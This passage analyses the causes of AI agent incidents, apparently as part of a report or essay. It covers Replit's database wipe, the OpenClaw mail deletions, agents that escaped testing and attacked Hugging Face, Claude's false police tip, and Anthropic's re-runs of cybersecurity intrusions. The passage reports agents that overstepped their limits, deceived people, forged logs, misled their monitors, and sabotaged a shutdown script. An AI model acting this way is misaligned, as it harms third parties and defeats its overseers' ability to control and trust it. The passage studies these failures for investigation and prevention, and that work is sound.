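Regulators and statisticians, however, have to decide which of several thousand incidents to investigate and whether incidents involving AI agents are becoming more common. They cannot do this by reading a separate essay on each incident. Medicine has long had the same problem. A death usually has several causes, but national statistics count it once, under an "underlying cause" that coders select using World Health Organization rules. The single code does not mean that the other conditions did no harm. The death certificate still lists them, and doctors who want to prevent such deaths read the whole certificate.

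The same arrangement could work for AI incidents if the people compiling the statistics set the rule for selecting a cause before seeing the cases, and if the record kept both the permission and the choice. Without a published rule, whoever fills in the form will choose the cause that seems abnormal or fixable to them. Amazon's engineers, a newspaper and a model developer would then code the same outage differently, and a rise in "AI-caused" incidents might reflect only a change in who filled in the forms.

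## What published incident accounts name as the cause

Outside investigations of AI agent incidents are rare, and most of what the public knows comes from the people involved, through a customer's posts or a company's post-mortem. These accounts are like case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes one patient in detail. They can show that something is possible and suggest why it happened, but they have no comparison group, so they can't show how often it happens or whether it would have happened without the suspected cause.

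### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI coding agent from Replit, a browser-based service for creating and running software. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the app's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin published his exchanges with the agent on X, including its explanation that it had panicked after seeing empty query results.

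After Replit's agent deleted data from a production database during a code freeze, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that this "should never be possible". He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat but not change anything. Both remedies imply that the configuration was the cause. The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, and nothing in the software enforced it.

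With separate databases, the command would have destroyed only test data, so the shared database was a but-for cause of the loss. The agent's choice was also a but-for cause, since it could have left the database alone, as Lemkin had asked. The empty query results are harder to classify, because the only evidence that they pushed the agent towards the command is the agent's own explanation.

### An inbox too large for the agent's memory

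Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent also had an instruction that nothing enforced. In February 2026 it deleted mail from her inbox after the instruction to wait for her approval apparently dropped out of its working memory. Yue wrote on X that this was a rookie mistake and that she had grown overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She also couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

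The agent's ability to delete mail was a but-for cause, because an agent that could only read and label messages would have deleted nothing. The lack of a working remote stop was a but-for cause only of the deletions that came after she first tried to stop the agent remotely.

The agent ran safely for weeks on a test inbox, which is some evidence that the lost instruction mattered. The routine was the same, and the test inbox was too small to overload the agent's memory. This is close to a comparison with one thing changed, though a real inbox differs from a test inbox in more than size. The agent still had a choice after losing the instruction, since Yue had asked for suggestions and it could have offered some.

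### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. Some of the agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5%.

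OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents. The impossible tasks were part of the configuration, though nobody meant to include them. Persistence is a tendency of the model, but OpenAI gave it more scope by letting some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The messages are harder to classify because people did not set them up in advance. An agent chose to post each message, which then helped induce the behaviour in the agents that read it.

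The evidence that hard tasks mattered is strong. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

However, an unsolved task may still be possible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If that share holds for the tasks, 269 to 359 of them cannot be solved as intended, which is more than the 198 that remain unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or models have passed some of these tasks by other means.

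An impossible task was also not enough by itself. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if it spread the tasks evenly, thousands of them had an unsolved task and never used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One noted this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. The intrusion into Hugging Face would not have happened without the attackers' choices, so together those choices were a but-for cause. Removing any one attacker would probably have changed little, since others were repeating and extending its work. Most of the attackers are therefore individually causes only under the NESS test, like the 26 mill owners who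 polluted the creek.

OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that reminding the agents of the limits could make a difference, even though the agents already had information about them. The experiments used the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's Codex product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. (A system prompt is a developer's standing instructions to a model.) With this set-up, the tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. By the excess-fraction formula, that would give a probability above 99% that the lighter research set-up was a but-for cause of a given break-in. But the figure describes how far the rate "can drop", the experiments changed the harness and the prompt together, and they measured a general tendency rather than replaying the attack.

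METR's findings point to another inducing condition, the agents' mistaken belief that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed without solving the tasks as intended, but they didn't submit them because of this belief. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and most of the agents would have had little reason to attack anyone if they had known that.

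OpenAI instead says the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions. Both accounts may be right about many of the agents. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs.

Flaws in a shared internal service made the escape possible, so they were enabling conditions. OpenAI also names a missing safeguard. It writes that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The lack of that system was a but-for cause only if the team would have stopped the tests after such an alert. On 27 June, an alert had led responders to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised there was no need to stop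 it.

### A false tip to the police

The harm in the fourth case was much smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, discloses that a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies the site as one that the Philadelphia police use to collect tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. The model filled in the tip form on a page about an unsolved murder.

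Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

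Live internet access was a but-for cause of the false tip, because an offline copy of the page would have sent nothing to the police. Claude's choice was also a but-for cause, because it could have picked a harmless task, such as summarising the page. Even an instruction to try out the form would not have required it to pose as a witness. The missing rule about forms was a but-for cause only if Claude would have obeyed it. Claude probably would have, but some of the other cases Anthropic disclosed involved it working around a restriction.

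Anthropic describes most of those cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the police tip well, because nothing was blocking the task and no rule forbade the form. The tip looks more like a bad choice within a very loose instruction. Anthropic addressed the configuration by turning off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and is addressing the choice by changing how it trains its models.

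Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In this case, that was partly luck, because the tip was marked as spam in the police site's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Enabling conditions | Possible inducing conditions | The agent's choice | Cause the account names |
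|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Shared database; a freeze that nothing enforced | Empty query results | To run a destructive command | Masad: the lack of separation between databases |
| OpenClaw | Power to delete mail; no working remote stop | Loss of the instruction to wait | To delete mail instead of suggesting deletions | Yue: her overconfidence and the lost instruction |
| Hugging Face | Flaws in the isolation; an alert that did not stop the tests | Impossible tasks; long runs; other agents' messages; a light prompt; fear of a scorer | To attack an outside company | OpenAI: impossible tasks, persistence and messages together |
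| Police tip | Live internet access; a form open to anyone | A loose task; no rule about forms | To invent a sighting | Anthropic: an unintended action by the model, which its instructions had not ruled out |

In all four cases, the but-for test clearly identifies the agent's choice and at least one enabling condition as causes. It does not clearly show whether the inducing conditions were causes. Yue's test inbox and OpenAI's figures provide some evidence about the effect of those conditions, but the Replit and Anthropic accounts provide almost none.

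The causes named in published accounts don't follow from the counterfactual test. In both the Replit and Anthropic incidents, an agent with too much access made a bad choice. Replit's Masad emphasised the access, while Anthropic's title and categories emphasise what the model did.

### Who wrote the accounts

Each author had something to gain or lose. Replit sells its agent, and a badly arranged database is easier to admit than an agent that ignores customers. Amazon had a similar interest when it blamed the Kiro outage on access controls. OpenAI emphasized a rare combination of events and the stronger safeguards in its products, both of which reassure its customers. Yue had less reason to protect the software, and she blamed herself, perhaps more than she should have.

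Courts have long given extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interest, and the same approach is useful for incident accounts. OpenAI disclosed that its training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles by forbidden means, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI gained little by admitting this, so the admission is more credible than its reassurances. But an investigator has to work out which interest is at stake, because admitting to a bad configuration can do a company very little harm if it draws attention away from the model.

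Companies also decide what to leave out of their accounts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents and had not responded to a question about it. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies may use as they are or customise. METR describes the instructions in general terms, saying that they told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. This description is enough to show that the agents knew the rule, but not enough for an outsider to test whether a different wording would have prevented the attack. That matters because OpenAI's own experiments suggest that prompts can have a large effect.

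Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a good reason, but the omissions limit what outsiders can check. The police tip is easier to examine than most cases because the police confirmed it and gave their own account.

The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. People write about a deleted database, but rarely about an agent that had the same access and stopped to ask. These four accounts therefore cannot establish how often broad access leads to harm, however careful they are.

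### Six days at OpenAI

Of these accounts, only METR's was written by outsiders, who investigated at OpenAI's request. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the agents' written reasoning.

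The agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had added the question of whether the benchmark contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR answered that it had, mainly through the impossible tasks. The answer seems right but is also convenient for OpenAI, since other people built the benchmark. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. METR therefore learned a good deal about what pushed the agents towards the attack during the tests, but much less about why the models were so easily pushed.

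OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. One redaction it notes concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

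A more basic limit comes from how OpenAI selected the records. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added records from a much fuller set of agents that had used the message board. METR traced a random sample of messages and concluded that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But to find out why those agents used the board, an investigator also needs records of agents that had equally hard tasks and didn't use it.

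The investigators could not run the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They therefore could not test what it would do with a solvable task or without the other agents' messages.

Three people could not read a thousand records, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. METR found that its analysis contained mistakes and often favored the agent under review. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change as routine diagnostics, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have made the incident sound too worrying. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying by its AI analysts but could not rule it out.

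The records were also not fully reliable, because in about 7% of them agents had made the log show something other than what they had done. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR notes that better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

### An agent's explanation of itself

After deleting a customer's database, Replit's agent explained to the upset customer, Lemkin, that it had panicked. A language model can produce a plausible story of panic whether or not anything like panic affected its earlier choice. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then restored it.

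OpenClaw and its owner, Yue, gave conflicting explanations. Yue thought her rule had dropped out of the agent's memory, but when she asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent said that it did and that it had violated the rule. This reply is weak evidence that the agent remembered the rule during the incident, because her question had just reminded it. A fix to how the software compresses memory might prevent a repeat if Yue is right, but would not help if the agent knew the rule and ignored it.

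Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because it can't be an excuse for something that hasn't happened yet and it may influence what the agent does next. METR's finding that agents knew the attack was out of scope rests on this kind of reasoning, and the finding is convincing because many agents wrote similar things without being asked. But the fact that an agent had a thought doesn't show that its action depended on it. Most of the 100 agents that METR's AI analyst labelled had several motives, and their records can't show whether they would still have attacked if one of those motives had been missing.

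To find out whether an agent's stated reason caused its action, investigators have to remove that reason and see whether the agent still acts. Anthropic did something like this with one of its own cybersecurity-evaluation incidents. An agent might attack a real system during a test because it thinks its environment is simulated, so researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

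## Re-running incidents with one thing changed

Anthropic's test with the edited record is an example of resampling. Researchers restart a model from a point in a recorded run, often after changing something in the record, and count how often it does the same thing over many tries. The model starts afresh each time and works only from the text it is given. An engineer couldn't be tested this way because they would remember the first attempt.

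### Restarting from a recorded point

To test whether some fact caused an agent's action, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Cut the record just before the action.
2. Have the model continue many times from the unedited record, and count how often it takes the action.
3. Change the fact in question, for instance by adding a line of output which shows that the target is a real company.
4. Have the model continue as many times from the edited record.
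5. Compare the two rates.

If *R* is the record up to the cut, *R′* the edited record and *A* the action, the effect of the edit is P(*A* | *R*) − P(*A* | *R′*). Measuring this effect requires re-runs from the unedited record too, because an agent that does not take the action after the edit might not have taken it in a re-run without the edit either.

Editing a run partway through is an intervention in Halpern's sense, since the researcher sets one variable and lets the later ones respond. Everything before the edit stays as it was, including the model's own earlier decisions. An edit 67 actions into a run therefore shows only what the new fact would have changed at that point. Finding out what would have happened if engineers had set up the task differently at the start requires a fresh run in a copy of the environment.

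The researcher also has to supply the responses to the agent's actions, because the systems it used may have changed or may belong to someone else. In Anthropic's longer re-runs, a Claude model made up the output of each command, and an AI grader judged what the tested model had done.

### Four intrusions and a changed verdict

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) is the fullest published use of resampling on real incidents. It covers four incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in every prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, built by the outside firm Irregular,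 had left a connection open without either company knowing. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the cyber misuse filters that Anthropic puts on its public products.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found working access to the internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
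| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared a name with a real company | Entered the real company's systems, and copied and altered user data | It lost access |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by accident | Entered a third party's machine and changed its settings | It used up its token budget |

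Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after a search of 141,006 runs. At that time the company judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment means whether a model acts as its developers intend. In their written reasoning, the models kept describing the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had believed this, "arguably reasonably", because of what the company had told them.

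By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was describing an operational failure together with two alignment issues. The September assessment calls these issues biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. The open connection and the prompts were the same in July as in September, but Anthropic had added a closer reading of the records, some work on the models' internal activity and a series of re-runs of the first three incidents.

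### Telling Mythos 5 that the internet was real

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped the attack. Anthropic tested this at two points in the record, once while the model was only exploring its surroundings and once just before it committed to publishing the package. The researchers edited the output at each point to point more clearly to a real internet or to a fake one, then let the model continue for five turns.

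At the later point, when the evidence suggested that the target was real, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs whichever way the evidence pointed. At the earlier point, the rates were between 74% and 89%. The model's stated doubts therefore had little influence on what it did.

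When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The belief in a simulation was therefore a cause of the attack, because removing it entirely would have blocked that route. But the model went ahead as long as there was any room for that belief, whereas a careful engineer would have stopped to check.

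To test whether the evidence in the original run was hard to interpret, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only 1% of its actions.

That comparison changes more than one thing. Taking away the earlier record removes the model's own reasoning and decisions, but also Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access, which was part of the configuration. The researchers also asked the copies the question directly, whereas during the incident the model had to raise it unprompted. So the gap between 1% and 79% shows that context mattered a great deal, but not whose contribution to it made the difference.

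In another test, Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it later fell to near zero. The false statement had been there from the start, so it can't explain the fall alone. Something that built up during the run must have contributed, and the model's own activity is the obvious candidate. The figure also rose back to about 40% after the software condensed the record a second time to save space, which fits that explanation.

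Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). Anthropic calls the effect small, but it is another reason not to treat the model's statements as direct reports of what it believed.

The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without it, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the record, the model stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs, but the rate fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope in the prompt would likely have kept Claude off the internet altogether. The reminder test makes this less certain, because an instruction whose effect halves within two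 turns may not last for hundreds. But a rule given at the start might have kept the model from forming the plan at all. Only re-runs of the original exercise from the beginning could settle this, and Anthropic does not report any.

### Telling Opus 4.7 that it had no permission

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company. When Anthropic paused the record and asked, the model agreed that the company was real in 89% of its answers, but in 75% of them it also thought it was authorised to be there. The researchers therefore tested evidence about whether the company was real separately from evidence about authorisation, while the model was dealing with the company's website.

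| Added to the record | Only read pages or data | Altered data, tried to get past a login, or scanned | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made no visible difference, as expected if the model already treated the company as real. The notice cut the more serious actions by nine-tenths. By the excess-fraction formula, the probability that the lack of such a notice was a but-for cause of one of those actions is (20.8 − 2.1) / 20.8, or about 90%.

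The percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 runs per row. That is enough to show that the notice had an effect, since a drop from 33 runs to 11 is very unlikely to be chance. But a test of this size could easily miss a change of ten or fifteen percentage points, so it can't show that the registration record had no effect.

The missing notice was an inducing condition, but the model could have reached the right answer without it. In re-runs of the key moments, Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. But when the researchers asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. So the attack depended both on the lack of a clear prohibition and on the model's failure to raise a question it could easily answer. The missing notice also shows that a cause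 can be blameless, since nobody would fault the company for not putting one up.

### A stop that seldom happened again

Anthropic's most encouraging result in July came from the internal research model. Late in the run, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack. Anthropic noted that this was the most recent of the three models and that the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but said it would need more tests to be confident.

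When the researchers restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of re-runs, so the original stop was unusual. Stopping still depended on the evidence, because the rate fell to zero when they replaced the company's name with an invented one.

A stopping rate of 5.5% per ten actions doesn't show how likely the model was to stop over a longer run. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The same uncertainty affects any re-run that covers a few actions from an incident that lasted for hours.

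The researchers then wrote the first sentence of the model's next piece of reasoning themselves. When that sentence said the situation was real, the model stopped every time, and when it said the situation was a simulation, the model continued every time. With a neutral sentence, included as a control, the model stopped in 14% of re-runs, compared with 5.5% when no sentence was inserted. If that difference is more than chance, interrupting the model's reasoning has some effect regardless of the wording. That effect is too small to explain the jump to 100%, but it might explain a smaller change.

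In one set of re-runs, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it could show that the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every re-run that started when its target went down. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of those that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. The lack of an exit was therefore very probably a but-for cause of the intrusion.

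The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 supports the same conclusion without any resampling. The model tried to abandon its task when it lost its target, and tried seven more times later, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. If the command had worked, the run would have ended before the model touched anyone else's system.

### Other models in the same place

Anthropic also ran the substitution test with other Claude models as the reference actors. It started each model just before the harmful step in three of the records and counted how often the model declined to continue in its next turn.

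| Model put in place | Mythos 5's record | Internal model's record | Opus 4.7's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that made the record | about 23% | near 0% | about 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | about 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

With Opus 5 as the substitute, Mythos 5's behaviour was decisive in its own incident, while the internal model's behaviour had almost no effect. With Mythos 5.1 as the substitute, the model's behaviour mattered in all three incidents. The substitute also inherits dozens or hundreds of actions that it might never have taken, so the test shows how it would respond to an attack that another model had already begun.

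By this measure, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time at the point where it committed to its plan, but in the test with edited evidence it acted outside its environment about 45% of the time from the same point. The two tests counted different things over different numbers of turns, so the absolute rates need careful interpretation. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

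To keep models from inheriting earlier actions, the researchers built exercises that each model started from scratch. An AI auditor simulated the surrounding world and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These exercises had a stated scope, which the real ones lacked, so stating the limits is not enough to restrain Mythos 5 when a task has no permitted solution.

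Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones. Opus 4.6 caused severe harm in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%, both less often than either of the newest models. Sonnet 5 caused severe harm in 12%. Mythos 5 looks more like an exception among Anthropic's models than part of a steady improvement.

In every run with severe harm, the model had written, correctly, that the simulated environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. A model that acts ruthlessly because it has correctly concluded that nothing is at stake might behave better on the real internet, or worse if it was holding back in the simulation because it suspected a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains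 the newer models' better results.

Researchers can also change the training and re-run the test. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its production models carried out the attack. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

A similar comparison involves Mythos 5 itself. Before its release, Anthropic trained one version partly on tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up. It released a version trained without these tasks, partly because its staff found that version more usable. Later, the researchers returned to a point midway through training and continued with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released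 Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, so the choice Mythos 5 made in the incident was probably caused in part by decisions people had made months earlier.

### Isolation, and a test with the internet left on

All these results concern the models' choices, and none of them rules out the open connection as a cause. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It calls the configuration error the proximate cause and says the error exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. In July it weighed one cause against the other, but by September it treated both as failures that needed fixing.

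An incident at AISI gives an idea of what Mythos 5 does when it is deliberately connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a comparison of two simulated networks in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

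Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. This comparison resembles a rough substitution test. Some of the prompts contained an error that made the agent think the challenge had no permitted solution, and if Mythos 5 received more of those prompts, the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models.

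The faulty prompts were not necessary for the behaviour, because in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. Other factors AISI lists are the agent's persistence, the open internet, the lack of live monitoring and the absence of any instruction against deceiving people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, re-created the evaluation in simulation to examine the model's part more closely. It found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, the model said that doing so would harm real people. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The results for other companies' models were similar but less marked. AISI (2026) concludes, much as Anthropic does, that a test environment must prevent harm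 however the model behaves, and that the model's failure to respect its limits was a separate contributor.

Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points to a different cause in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He notes that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment, Anthropic's were connected by accident and AISI's were connected on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says.

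Anthropic's re-runs allow a partial check of that claim, because the company ran several monitors over the records of the first three incidents. New monitors that watch for attempts to leave a test environment, and can block them, caught the behaviour reliably. Another new system, which reviews the agent's reasoning and actions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers hid the model's written reasoning and showed the system only the messages, commands and results, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning, which insistently described everything as simulated, had misled the monitor as well. Monitoring would therefore have prevented much of the harm, but only if it could act in time and did not rely on the agent's own account of what it was doing.

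### Did the instructions cause the resistance to shutdown?

A 2025 dispute over why some AI models resisted shutdown centred on a single change to their instructions. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some of OpenAI's models sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could keep working, in some runs even when told to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

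Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they repeated the experiment with an instruction that made clear which order took priority. The models they tested stopped resisting, so the ambiguity was a but-for cause of those models' sabotage.

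Palisade replied by testing more models and more wordings. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish agreed that clearer and more emphatic instructions affected the results. But they found that several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to. The models were also less likely to obey this instruction in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

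The two findings are compatible, because ambiguous instructions can induce the behaviour in some models without being necessary for it in others. The DeepMind result shows that an instruction people could easily have written would have prevented the behaviour in the models tested, which is what matters most to anyone deploying them. It doesn't reveal the motive, since a model with some tendency to preserve itself might also obey an unambiguous order.

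### Finding the decisive step

To resample, an investigator has to choose a point in the record to restart from, and a long record has thousands. Researchers have been trying to automate the search, mostly for ordinary failures in which a group of agents gets a task wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang et al., 2025) set out the problem and introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure records from 127 multi-agent systems.

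Their definition of a "decisive error" applies a but-for test to single steps. A step qualifies if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. The decisive error is the earliest step that qualifies. Several later steps may also pass the test, so choosing the earliest is a rule of causal selection.

Early scores were poor. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Those results came from the models of early 2025 and are weak evidence of what current models could do. Human experts had decided which error was decisive by reading the records, so the benchmark measured agreement with people's judgment of what would have happened, a limitation that better models would not fix.

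Later methods test that judgment by correcting the step and re-running it. AgenTracer, also from 2025, replaces steps in failed runs with corrected ones, checks which replacements lead to success and uses the results to train an error-finding model. DoVer, which Ming Ma and colleagues published in December 2025, has an AI propose where a run went wrong, edits the message or plan at that point and lets the agents continue. In its main tests, DoVer turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed explanations.

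Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. The but-for test implies this, since a failure that depends on several steps has several causes, and it casts doubt on any benchmark that accepts only one right answer per record. A successful repair can also mislead because the edit may contain a hint that makes the whole task easier, or because the run might have succeeded on a second try without any edit. Unedited re-runs are therefore as necessary here as in Anthropic's experiments.

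To use these methods on an incident, an investigator would have to define failure as the harm happening, because an agent may complete its task and still do damage. Anthropic came close to this in its replays when it put Opus 5 in Mythos 5's place just before the plan to publish the package. Opus 5 declined every time, which makes that step a good candidate for the decisive one, although a single turn doesn't show whether Opus 5 would have returned to the plan later.

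### Who is able to re-run an incident

Re-running an incident requires the model that was involved, and OpenAI had deactivated the main one in the Hugging Face attack. A company may have good reasons to withdraw a dangerous model, but if it also denies investigators a protected copy, they cannot test claims about what the model would have done. A successor is not an adequate substitute, as the differences between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 show.

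METR has proposed what outside investigators should receive after a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main items:

- the ability to run every model involved and to try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- complete records, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident;
- interviews with staff;
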